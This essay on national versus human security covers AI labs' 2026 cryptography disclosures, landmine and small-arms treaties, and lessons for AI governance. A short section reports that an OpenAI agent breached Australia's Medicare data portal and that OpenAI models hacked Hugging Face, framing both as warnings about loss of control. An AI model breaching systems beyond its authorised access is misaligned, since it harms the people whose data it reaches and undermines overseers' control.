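On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* explains that ordinary people rely on cryptography for bank logins, calls and chats, and that it can also secure a city's electricity grid. Many common methods depend on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant,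 but recovering them from the product should take far longer than anyone can wait. A mathematical shortcut could let an eavesdropper read messages without the key. No software maker can repair a weakness in the mathematics, as one could repair the flaw in the earlier example of the electricity grid, so everyone who uses the affected method has to switch to another.

AI companies told the American government first that they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays an Axios report that private talks began in the summer between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another federal body. The companies had not broken encryption, but they reported much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics.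 The administration asked them to pause the work. Constantin writes that it is unclear whether all of them did, and The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic continued testing. National security officials can evidently ask for restraint, though they may not have obtained it in this case.

On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency wrote its guidance mainly for classified and military networks and their contractors. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery the next day. The centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic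 research* (Martin, 2026). EU officials knew less, and *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (Зеркало.az, 2026), a Russian-language summary of a Politico article, describes them trying to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel told Politico that he expected crucial details to arrive late.

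Neither the companies nor the government named the affected methods or revealed whether the discoveries only weaken them or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say they are also withholding their techniques and the exact dates of discovery, and that they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that "American labs are not the only research labs". According to Constantin, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. That would endanger anyone with private messages, so supporters of human security have their own strong reason to want AI companies' secrets guarded.

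The NSA and two other agencies put the nation first in a joint statement, which calls American leadership essential to the security of the country's digital infrastructure and promises to upgrade it "with the interests of the American people front of mind". People elsewhere can still follow the main advice, because the post-quantum standards are public and use different mathematics. Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of the country's internet traffic, and that automatic updates will extend it to most users of reputable services.

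Whitehouse also told the public not to worry about their bank accounts, because he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The threat would remain "the domain of national security". That reassures people who fear thieves, but a dissident or an investigative journalist fears a state, and Whitehouse expects states to be able to use the weakness. In *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, Sabin (2026) reports that the NSA itself warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. A new encryption method will protect the messages a journalist sends next year but not those a hostile agency has already stored, so she has good reason to want to know now which of her old messages are at risk.

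Under a human security approach, the companies would have warned hospital networks, emergency response teams and civilian standards bodies in many countries at about the same time as they warned the NSA. They would have named the affected methods without explaining how to attack them, and plainly advised people at special risk which services to avoid. Rich governments would have helped poorer hospitals pay for the switch.

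More people would also have had a say in whether to keep the vulnerabilities secret. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that such decisions should involve people outside the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security establishment. The American government has a process for weighing secrecy against disclosure, but he thinks it favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, so it can have an interest in leaving a weakness in place. Soghoian asks whether it already knew of these weaknesses, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer. More reassuringly, Constantin reports that since the summer the companies' disclosures have led the NSA to warn the public sooner than even the companies had expected.

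Naming the methods would also have shown attackers where to look. Whether people end up safer depends on how much naming speeds up the defenders and the attackers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if the method isn't named, hostile hackers find the weakness in month 24 and hospitals finish switching in month 36, so patients are exposed for 12 months. If naming it means the hackers find the weakness in month 15 and the hospitals finish in month 24, the exposure falls to 9 months. If the hackers find it in month 6 instead, the exposure rises to 18 months.

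Keeping the name secret may also gain less time than defenders of the secrecy hope. Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common type of encryption. A foreign intelligence service can make the same inference, but a hospital administrator probably can't. The secrecy also failed to prevent public alarm. Johnson describes online fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

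Warning more governments would also have been risky, because some would have used the weakness to read their own citizens' messages while it lasted. Supporters of human security should take that risk particularly seriously. A careful supporter would therefore brief hospitals and standards bodies but not every interior ministry, and someone would have to decide which governments to trust. Soghoian also warns that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take down important systems. A hospital that loses access to its records during a botched upgrade also harms its patients.

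Both framings support replacing the weak cryptography, which is the main remedy, and keeping the attack itself secret. They differ over whether to name the method publicly and over who decides. The national security case on naming the method is reasonable but unproven, because it depends on dates that outsiders cannot estimate. Its case on who decides is weaker, because a few independent cryptographers and civilian officials could review the decision under a duty of confidentiality without revealing anything to attackers.

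### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

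No rival state was behind the breach and the company comes from an allied country, so a national security official would mainly want to know whether a hostile state could get in by the same route. A supporter of human security would start with the patients, and would require the company to notify the Australian authorities within days of discovering a breach. The authorities would then have to tell anyone whose records the agent had reached. Some of these early warnings would be wrong, and a notice sent before the flaw was fixed could alert criminals to it.

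Supporters of existential security care more about the agent's behaviour than about the damage. The Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. Someone worried about extinction would treat both incidents as small warnings about loss of control and want every developer to see the details.

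The American government heard promptly about the cryptographic weaknesses, while the Australian government did not hear about a breach of its own portal for about three months. That fits the human security complaint that people's protection depends too much on which government they have. But this is only one comparison, and how much blame OpenAI deserves depends on when it discovered the breach.

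### Predictions to check against the record

National security and human security also involve expectations about how states behave, which the history of treaties and emergencies can support or undermine. The premise of state-centred reasoning is that governments put their own survival and power first. Supporters of human security expect that a rule protecting people can change behaviour even when nobody enforces it, because governments and armies dislike the stigma of breaking it.

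Unless two terms are defined in advance, a defender of the claim could explain away any result. A weapon counts as useful to a state if the state's armed forces bought it, stockpiled it or planned operations around it in the five years before talks on a ban began. A state counts as threatened if a neighbour has invaded it, or has recently invaded another country and keeps forces within reach.

| Reasoning | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
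|---|---|---|
| State-centred | Powerful states stay out of bans on weapons that are useful to them | Several of the largest military powers join such a ban and destroy their stocks |
| State-centred | Members of a ban leave when they come under threat | Most threatened members stay and keep to the rules while the threat lasts |
| State-centred | In an emergency, governments supply their own citizens before they share | Rich states share scarce supplies while many of their own citizens still wait |
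| Human security | The norm spreads beyond the treaty's members | Non-members make, use and sell the weapon as much as before |
| Human security | Harm to people falls | Casualties do not fall within ten years, or fall no faster than those from similar weapons without a ban |

If powerful states refuse to sign a ban but largely stop using the weapon, the state-centred prediction about signatures and the human security prediction about conduct both come true. A ban on a weapon that no army wants doesn't test either prediction. Falling casualties may only mean that a war has ended, so the last row compares them with casualties from similar weapons.

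The cryptography case will be a further test. A state-centred observer should expect American agencies to name the affected methods only after their most sensitive networks have switched away from them. If the agencies name the methods publicly before then, that observer will have been wrong. A supporter of human security who believes that public criticism changes official conduct should expect people outside the intelligence agencies to have a say the next time an AI company reports such a weakness. If the same few officials and companies again decide alone, that will count against the belief.

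## Landmines: what a treaty without the major military powers achieved

These expectations can be checked against nearly three decades of evidence from the landmine ban. Since 1997, most of the world's governments have given up anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the treaty. Supporters of human security consider the treaty their greatest success because it put the safety of farmers and children ahead of armies' use of a common weapon.

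### A negotiation that any state could block

Governments first tried to limit mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty. Its members decide by consensus, so any state can block a decision. In May 1996 they agreed on a weak revision of the convention's protocol on mines. Mines had to contain enough metal for a detector to find them, and mines scattered from aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves after a time. An army could still lay long-lived mines by hand if it fenced and watched the field. States could delay some of these requirements for nine years, and no state had to give up its mines.

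By then a movement for a complete ban was under way. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), six organisations founded the campaign in October 1992 after seeing what mines did to the communities where they worked. The founders included Human Rights Watch and a foundation of American Vietnam veterans. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose surgeons operated on mine victims, usually avoids public campaigns but called for a ban in 1994. Its 1996 study of 26 conflicts concluded that anti-personnel mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome.

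In October 1996 Canada hosted about fifty governments that favoured action on landmines. At the close, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting every willing state back to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria drafted a text, and delegates met in Oslo in September 1997 to settle it, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide disputed points. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a right to withdraw in wartime, among other changes. The conference refused, and the United States did not join the treaty.

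On 3 December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty. *The Landmine Ban and NGOs*, an essay on the campaigners' use of communications technology, reports that governments changed their views in less than fifteen months. The treaty forbids members to use, make, stockpile or trade anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, and those that can afford it must help survivors.

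Canada gave up the participation of the largest military powers to get a strong text. States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons, the subject of a 2026 conference under the same 1980 convention, face much the same choice.

### How campaigners changed the question

The political scientist Richard Price explained the campaign's success in a 1998 article, *Reversing the Gun Sights*. Armies had long treated mines as routine defensive equipment and left military engineers to decide how many to lay. Campaigners first publicized the harm by publishing counts of amputees and pointing out that a mine costing a few dollars could cost hundreds to remove. Surgeons, deminers and veterans shared this information with officials and one another through an international network.

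Campaigners also attached the new demand to rules that governments already accepted, a technique Price called grafting. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, which a mine cannot do. Most governments had renounced chemical weapons, so the idea that some weapons are unacceptable was familiar.

Finally, campaigners shifted the burden of proof from the weapon's critics, who had traditionally carried it, to defence ministries, which now had to show that their need for mines outweighed the harm to civilians. Each government that gave up its mines made it harder for the others to justify keeping theirs. The Red Cross study was so important in this debate because it disputed the officers' military case, which they expected to be their strongest.

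Although campaigners spoke of human security, their work resembles the return to ordinary politics that Ole Wæver recommended. They took the subject of landmines away from defence ministries and opened it to doctors, foreign ministers and the public. The emergency they described led to a treaty with deadlines and reporting requirements, and gave no government new powers over its people.

Price's account explains why governments signed. It leaves open how much they gave up by signing, and whether anyone became safer.

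### Stockpiles, trade and cleared land

Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. It estimates that non-members' stocks have also fallen, from about 160 million in 1999 to perhaps fewer than 50 million. That decline is somewhat doubtful, because campaigners originally credited China alone with 110 million mines and China later put its stock at under five million, so some of the missing mines may never have existed. The non-members' total also fell because some countries joined the treaty and were no longer counted in it.

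The effect on trade is easier to see. From 1999 until late 2024, the campaign's researchers never conclusively documented one state supplying another with anti-personnel mines. At least nine states outside the treaty, including China, Russia and the United States, adopted formal export moratoriums. The US moratorium dates from 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it, although some of the treaty's campaigners had also pressed for the moratorium.

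Twelve non-members still reserve the option of making mines, and four of them (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appear to be producing or developing them now. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the campaign began its annual reports in 1999. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since February 2022. Armed groups also laid mines in ten member states between mid-2024 and October 2025. Such groups cannot join the treaty and often build their own mines.

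Clearance has been slow. In 2024 members released about 1,115 square kilometres of suspected land, roughly the area of Hong Kong. Teams concluded from interviews and records that they did not need to search four-fifths of it, and they destroyed at least 105,640 mines on the rest. Only five members have finished clearing their territory since 2014, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. UN News reported that Oman, which finished in 2025, was the first since 2020. Members had hoped to finish clearance by 2025, but 32 still have deadlines, and 26 of those have been at work for twenty years or more. The mine clearance charity MAG reports in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) that the area released fell in 2025, and that at least 65 countries and territories have known or suspected contamination.

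### What the casualty figures can show

The campaign has counted deaths and injuries every year since 1999. Its earlier reports list about 9,200 casualties for 1999 and about 3,300 for 2013, the lowest year on record. Wars in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere then pushed the figure above 8,000 in 2016. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 6,929 casualties for 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians. That is above the treaty-era average of 6,374 a year from 1999 to 2024 (165,724 ÷ 26).

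The fall up to 2013 does not prove that the treaty worked, and the rise since then does not prove that it failed. The total covers much more than the treaty bans, including anti-vehicle mines, leftover cluster munitions and unexploded shells. The breakdown for recent years shows how much this matters:

| Year | All casualties | From factory-made anti-personnel mines | From improvised mines |
|---|---|---|---|
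| 2020 | 7,093 | 439 | 2,126 |
| 2021 | 5,544 | 414 | 1,741 |
| 2022 | 4,709 | 628 | 1,517 |
| 2023 | 5,757 | 833 | 2,071 |
| 2024 | 6,279 | 1,540 | 2,077 |

Factory-made anti-personnel mines, the weapon that the campaign set out to remove from state arsenals, caused about 6 per cent of recorded casualties in 2020 and about 25 per cent in 2024. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because researchers could not identify the type of every mine. The treaty also bans improvised mines that a person can set off, but it has little influence over the armed groups that lay most of them.

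Half the world's casualties in 2025 were in two countries outside the treaty, Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602). Syria's figure rose by more than 50 per cent after the fall of the Assad government, because people were returning to homes and fields full of explosives.

The count also depends on who is able to report, so a government that keeps researchers away will seem to have fewer victims. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026), published in June, listed 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025, well under half the number in the final report five months later.

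The most awkward gap is that the series starts in the year the treaty took effect, so it has no count of casualties from before then. Campaigners in the 1990s often cited about 26,000 casualties a year, but that was a rough estimate, and comparing it with a later count of individual cases would overstate the treaty's effect. The headline total also doesn't allow a comparison with similar weapons that remained legal.

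Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines are more informative than the broader figures. Researchers traced fewer than 450 a year to these mines in 2020 and 2021, as one would expect if most states had stopped laying them. The number more than tripled by 2024, as Myanmar's army and Russia were laying them in large numbers. This is consistent with the ban protecting people where armies observe it, but a general decline in wars between states before 2022 would have produced a similar pattern.

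### Mine clearance in Mozambique

Casualty figures leave out people whom mines harm without exploding, such as a farmer who cannot use the road to market. *Landmines and Spatial Development* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, 2025) measured this kind of harm in Mozambique, the only country to go from heavily mined (in 1992) to mine-free (in 2015).

The three economists compiled a map of suspected minefields and a record of clearance operations, then compared these with satellite measurements of light at night, a common proxy for economic activity where local statistics are poor. Places grew brighter after clearance but had not been growing brighter in the years before, so deminers were not simply following an economic recovery. Light also did not increase where teams investigated land that earlier surveys had wrongly marked as mined, so the mere arrival of deminers, with their wages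 and vehicles, is unlikely to explain the result.

In the economists' simulations, clearing mines produced far larger gains through better access to markets than on the cleared land itself. If mines close the only road between a district and a port, every farmer in the district loses buyers, including those whose own fields are safe. Failing to clear transport routes first had a large cost in the simulations, so an agency that measures its success by the number of mines it removes could choose the wrong places to start.

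The study suggests that the narrow and broad versions of human security are harder to separate than the dispute between them implies. Canada and Norway promoted the mine ban as protection from violence, but clearing mines also gave people livelihoods, which are a concern of the broad version. However, Chiovelli and colleagues evaluated clearance rather than the treaty. Clearance in Mozambique began before 1997, and donors could have paid for it without a ban. The treaty added a legal deadline for clearance and gave affected members the right to seek help.

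### Five members leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended that their countries leave the treaty. Finland announced the same plan two weeks later. The three Baltic withdrawals, the first by any member, took effect on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will produce mines. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined during 2025 and 2026, so the treaty now has 162 members.

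The five governments argue that Russia never accepted the ban and has used mines throughout its war in Ukraine, so the treaty restrains only the side that expects to be attacked. Finland's border with Russia is more than 1,300 kilometres long, far too long for its army to hold in strength. Mines slow an attacker cheaply while the defenders gather. A country that lays them on its own soil has good reason to map them, fence them off and remove them afterwards.

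Human security can also be an argument for mines. After the killings of civilians under Russian occupation in Bucha and other Ukrainian towns, a family in eastern Estonia may well fear occupation more than a marked minefield. If mines make an invasion less likely, they could protect that family as well as the state.

This case is weaker because the countries' own commanders had recently rejected it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines cites Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, who said in January 2024 that his forces had far more efficient weapons. He added that mines do little against mechanised infantry and that minefields need constant watching. His Estonian counterpart, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that Estonia could defend itself without leaving the treaty. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not see anti-personnel mines as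 a critical capability.

Merilo spoke only of current needs, and commanders can change their minds. Russian troops in Ukraine have often attacked on foot in small groups, against which anti-personnel mines are most useful. President Zelensky called the mines he received from Washington essential to stopping Russian assaults. But Finland did not publish the review of the question it finished in March 2025, and its prime minister said when he announced the withdrawal that the country faced no immediate military threat. The ministers of the other four countries asked for "flexibility and freedom of choice". The withdrawals look more like insurance and a signal to Moscow than a response to a publicly demonstrated military need.

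In July 2025 Ukraine informed the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the end of its war with Russia. The treaty has no provision for suspension, allows no reservations and does not let a state withdraw during an armed conflict. Ukraine relies on the general principle of treaty law that a fundamental change of circumstances may release a state from its obligations. It says it joined in reliance on the security assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States gave it in 1994. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines answers that this principle does not apply during armed conflict, and that Ukraine knew it was accepting a treaty written for wartime. The campaign has the better legal argument, but Ukraine faces an invasion by one of the states that gave those assurances.

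American policy changed too. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to transfer anti-personnel mines to anyone or to help others use them, except on the Korean Peninsula. It announced in November 2024 that it was sending some to Ukraine, and in December that it would send more. In 2025 the United States, on which mine clearance programmes depended heavily, froze its funding for the whole sector.

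Seven members of the treaty, not counting Russia's ally Belarus, shared a land border with Russia at the start of 2025. Five have since left, Ukraine claims an exemption, and only Norway has stayed without claiming one. State-centred reasoning predicts roughly this result.

### Did the norm work, or did mines not matter?

The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* that the treaty changed the conduct of both members and non-members, including the United States. He credits the social standard the treaty set rather than enforcement by leading states, and says that even governments that had never accepted the standard came under pressure to explain departures from it. E-International Relations' review of the book notes his finding that several non-members have partly adapted to the ban and support an eventual complete prohibition.

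For a long time, the United States was his best example. It used mines in the 1991 Gulf War and after that, as far as researchers know, only one mine munition, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also became one of the largest donors to mine clearance abroad.

A sceptic would reply that the great powers gave up a weapon they hardly needed. An air force that can destroy an advancing column from a distance has little use for mines that may also injure its own troops. Campaigners cannot easily dismiss this argument, because the Red Cross used a version of it to win support for the ban. The sceptic can also point out that the United States insisted on an exception for Korea, the one place where its planners still relied on mines.

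Some of the record does not fit this explanation. Britain, France, Germany and Japan are considerable military powers, and all of them joined and destroyed stocks that their armies had thought worth keeping. Finland, which borders Russia, joined in 2012. Myanmar and Russia show that armies with or without modern weapons can still find uses for mines, so the weapon was never worthless. But none of the first four countries expected a hostile army at a land border in 1997, and all had American protection.

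The years since 2022 come closest to testing the norm against mines, because the military value of mines rose while the norm stayed the same. The norm had some effect. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern about American deliveries of mines, and Washington disclosed neither the types nor the quantities, though the reason may have been military secrecy rather than embarrassment. But the deliveries went ahead, and several members bordering Russia left the treaty. The evidence suggests that stigma can outweigh a modest military advantage but fails when a government believes its survival is at stake.

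Treaties can still achieve a good deal despite that limit. Most mine victims have lived far from any front between great powers, in places such as Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique, where one more minefield had little military value but did great harm to civilians.

### Which lessons carry over to advanced AI

Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, compared campaigns from landmines to nuclear disarmament. He concluded that such campaigns need a high level of uncertainty about policy, an opportunity to reframe the issue, substantial resources and strategic partners. Governments are uncertain about advanced AI, and the reframing is well under way. Resources are a greater problem. Makers of anti-personnel mines earned little from them and rarely fought the ban, whereas AI campaigners face some of the richest companies in the world.

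They also lack the kind of victim who made the case against mines. A surgeon could show a minister a photograph of a child who had lost a leg, and nobody disputed the cause. A man arrested after a false facial match can tell his story, but someone whose loan application an algorithm rejects may never learn why. Nobody can testify to a catastrophic loss of control before it happens, and a campaign that waits until then will be too late. Governments have occasionally acted earlier. In 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before these were in wide use, though those too were of minor military importance.

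The mine treaty could define what it banned in one sentence, as a device set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Soldiers may still use a mine that they detonate themselves, because a person then decides when it explodes. No comparable line separates dangerous AI from other AI, since the same model may be able to repair a hospital's software and to break into it. An AI treaty could prohibit particular uses, such as weapons that select human targets without a person's decision. A limit on general capability would have to rely on a measure such as the computing power used in training, and developers would keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing power.

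The comparison with landmines is weakest on military value. The Red Cross could argue that mines were rarely decisive, but Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to be decisive. Nobody can ask a government to give up advanced AI on the ground that it is useless. The nearest equivalent to the Red Cross study would be evidence that convinced military officers that a system nobody can control is of no use even to its owner. *The Manhattan Trap* made that point as part of its argument.

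An AI treaty would need far stricter verification than the mine ban has had. Mines are small and easy to hide, and the mine ban treaty has no inspectorate. Members report on themselves, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines describes its own monitoring as "not a technical verification system". Greece missed its deadline for destroying its stocks in 2008 and Ukraine in 2010, and both still have mines. Other members could tolerate this because a few hundred thousand hidden mines would not change the balance of power. Large data centres are much easier to find than mines, but satellite images cannot show what is running inside them, and a single secret AI project might be decisive.

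The members of the mine treaty could also get rid of many mines without the great powers, since those mines lay in their own depots and fields. But American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI models, so a treaty without both countries would leave out most of the models it was meant to control. Middle powers do have an advantage that Canada and Norway lacked. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and AI companies want customers everywhere. A group of states could bar models that had not passed agreed safety tests. That would protect people from unsafe products sold in those countries, but it would not cover a system that a foreign laboratory or army kept for its own use.

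## Small arms: controlling a widespread and legally traded technology

Diplomats use the term "small arms" for weapons that one person can carry and fire, such as pistols and rifles. They usually discuss these together with light weapons such as mortars, which need a small crew. Governments could not ban guns as they banned landmines, because soldiers, police officers, hunters and sport shooters all use guns lawfully. AI models also have many lawful users, so in this respect they are more like guns than landmines.

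The Small Arms Survey, a research organisation in Geneva, estimates in *Global Firearms Holdings* that the world had just over a billion firearms in 2017. Civilians owned 857 million of them, or 85 per cent, up from 650 million in 2006. Armies had 133 million and police forces 23 million, so a treaty that disarmed every army would leave most guns in civilian hands. According to the Survey's *More than one billion firearms in the world*, American civilians own about four in ten of the world's firearms.

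In 2021, the latest year in the Survey's count, guns killed more than 250,000 people in murders, wars and police shootings, not counting suicides, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US Gun Violence Is Too High, But 39 Countries Are Still Worse* (2025). That is 3.3 deaths per 100,000 people, up from 3.1 the year before. Guns killed about 45 times as many people in 2021 as mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured. Think Global Health's *A Roadmap to Effective Gun Violence Policy* places nearly 60 per cent of firearm deaths in 2023 in six countries: the United States, Brazil, Colombia, India, Mexico and Venezuela.

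Even under the narrow version of human security, violent deaths on this scale are a serious concern. A defence ministry has less reason to be concerned, since most of the victims are killed by compatriots and the deaths hardly change the country's power relative to its rivals.

### The 2001 Programme of Action

The UN General Assembly took up small arms in December 1995, and two groups of experts did the preparatory work for a conference in New York in July 2001. The Small Arms Survey (2002) reports that UN officials were anxious to keep the issue within the UN after the landmine campaign had gone outside it. Delegates therefore sought a text that every government would accept, including the largest makers and buyers of guns.

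Governments at the conference described the problem differently, and each description favoured a different remedy. Latin American countries saw guns mainly as a criminal trafficking problem and wanted the conference to deal with smuggling. The European Union focused more on export controls, and southern African countries on recovery after wars. The main dispute was over whether to discuss only illegal guns or legal ones too. Those who wanted the wider scope pointed out that most illegal guns start out legal.

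On the first day John Bolton, the American under-secretary of state for arms control, listed what his government would not support. The dispute centred on two paragraphs of the draft. One asked states to "seriously consider the prohibition of unrestricted trade and private ownership" of small arms made for military purposes. The other would have allowed exports only to governments and to buyers they had authorised. The United States cited its constitution against the first, and its delegation included members of the National Rifle Association, the gun owners' lobby. Bolton argued that the second would rule out help for "an oppressed non-state group defending itself from a genocidal government".

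Bolton's second objection is a human security argument. When a government is killing its own people, a rule that only governments may buy guns protects that government. But letting suppliers arm rebels also gets guns to groups that massacre civilians, and the supplier decides which kind of group it is dealing with.

African states, which had suffered most from the trade, insisted on both paragraphs until about six in the morning on 21 July, after the conference should have ended. They gave way in return for a public statement by the conference's president, Camilo Reyes of Colombia, who blamed "the concerns of one State". The United States dropped its opposition to a 2006 review conference.

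The United States was less isolated than Reyes implied. According to the Small Arms Survey, other governments that supplied armed groups kept quiet and let the United States take the blame. China refused any mention of human rights violations. China, the Arab states and the United States opposed a commitment to negotiate a binding treaty on marking and tracing guns.

In the resulting Programme of Action, states made political promises with no legal force. Each promised to pass laws on making, importing and exporting small arms, to have manufacturers put a unique mark on every gun, and to keep track of the guns its own forces hold. States also promised to consider, before approving an export, whether the guns might end up in the illegal trade. Human Rights Watch called the programme a "Program of Inaction". It did lead to a 2005 agreement on common standards for marking and tracing guns, but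 that agreement is not binding either.

By June 2026 governments were less willing to let one or two states hold up a text. At that year's meeting on the Programme, the United States demanded separate votes on three paragraphs, including one on technology transfer, and Iran demanded them on two that mentioned smuggling by sea. Delegates rejected these demands by 94 votes to 3, with 24 abstentions, and then adopted the whole document by 128 to 1, with one abstention, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The rules of the 2001 conference, which still applied, permit a vote when consensus fails. Delegates in 2001 could therefore have tried to outvote the United States, but they wanted the agreement of the country whose citizens own the most guns. In 2026 delegates went ahead without that agreement, and the American delegation dissociated itself from about a dozen paragraphs.

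### West Africa's stricter rules

West African governments had already gone further. In October 1998 the members of ECOWAS, the regional bloc, signed a moratorium, proposed by Mali, on importing, exporting and making small arms. It too was only a political promise. In 2006 they signed a binding convention to replace it, which took effect in 2009. The convention reverses the usual presumption that states may trade small arms. A member may not buy or sell them across borders unless it first obtains an exemption through ECOWAS, for purposes such as defence, policing or peacekeeping, so its neighbours can learn of a purchase before the guns arrive.

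The convention also contains versions of both rules that African states had given up in New York. It bans transfers to armed groups that the importing state has not authorised. It also bars civilians from owning light weapons and requires governments to regulate civilian ownership of small arms.

Agreement is not always easier to reach within a region, however. In the months before the New York conference, China used the consensus rule of the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asian security body, to block even a joint declaration on small arms.

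The West African convention also could not stop guns that came from outside the region. After the Libyan government fell in 2011, fighters carried looted weapons across the Sahara and used them in a rebellion in Mali. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, where much of the region's fighting now takes place, left ECOWAS in January 2025. Wars on this scale make it hard to credit the convention with reducing violence, though more guns might have arrived without it.

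### The Arms Trade Treaty

Campaigners meanwhile worked for a binding global treaty on arms exports. The Small Arms Survey (2014) describes an early version, a 1997 code of conduct that would in effect have barred sales to any country that failed one of its tests, such as promoting democracy. This proved too ambitious, so in 2001 a group of organisations rewrote the text around obligations that states already had, much as the landmine campaigners had done. A public campaign followed in 2003. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the last negotiating conference in March 2013. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote on 2 April.

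The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) covers tanks, warships and missiles as well as small arms. Before approving an export, an official must check whether the treaty prohibits it outright. A state may not allow a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or its other treaty obligations, or one if it knows the recipient would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. The arms trade researcher Nicholas Marsh counts these prohibitions among the treaty's most important strengths.

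If no bar applies, the official assesses whether the weapons would undermine peace and security, and whether someone could use them for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, terrorism or organised crime. The official must also consider the risk of violence against women and children, and any measures that might reduce the dangers. If an "overriding risk" remains, the state must refuse the export.

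Suppose a police force that has fired on demonstrators orders 5,000 rifles. One government may refuse because it judges the risk of more shootings to be overriding, while another may accept a promise of human rights training and approve the sale. Both can say they have complied, because the treaty does not define "overriding" and lets no outside body review the decision. NTI's *Arms Trade Treaty (ATT)* notes that there is little verification. The treaty also lacks the two paragraphs dropped in 2001, since it leaves civilian ownership to national law and contains no general ban on supplying armed groups.

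The ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) lists 118 members in August 2026 and another 25 states that have signed but not ratified. Britain, France and Germany are members, and China joined in 2020. Russia and India never signed. The United States signed in 2013, but the Senate never approved the treaty, and on 18 July 2019 the Trump administration notified the UN that it did not intend to join. According to Impakter's *UN Arms Trade Treaty's Difficult First Decade*, non-members among the 25 largest exporters accounted for 62 per cent of recorded exports in 2020.

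China's membership is only weak evidence against the prediction that powerful states avoid limits on useful weapons, because the treaty lets each exporter judge its own sales, and a determined government can avoid most of its requirements. Much of the members' work in 2026 was also voluntary. At their August conference, they approved extra guidance on assessing the risk of gender-based violence and asked for a framework of possible guidance on what arms companies should do about human rights.

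### Did the agreements change anything?

Chatham House's *The Arms Trade Treaty and Human Security* (2015) proposed judging the treaty by the difference it makes to people whose lives armed violence would otherwise destroy. There is little evidence on what difference it has made to them, and most of that evidence concerns paperwork.

Members of the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) must report their arms exports and imports every year. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) gives a reporting rate for 2024 of 68 per cent, measured ten months after the deadline. Late reports may raise it, as they raised the rate for 2021 from 62 to 72 per cent. New members without an established control system lower the overall rate. Among the 61 states that already had to report for 2015, the rate for 2024 was 83 per cent.

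A government may also restrict its report to other members, and 31 per cent of reports are restricted this way. If that share holds for 2024, the public can read reports from about 47 per cent of the states required to submit one (0.68 × 0.69).

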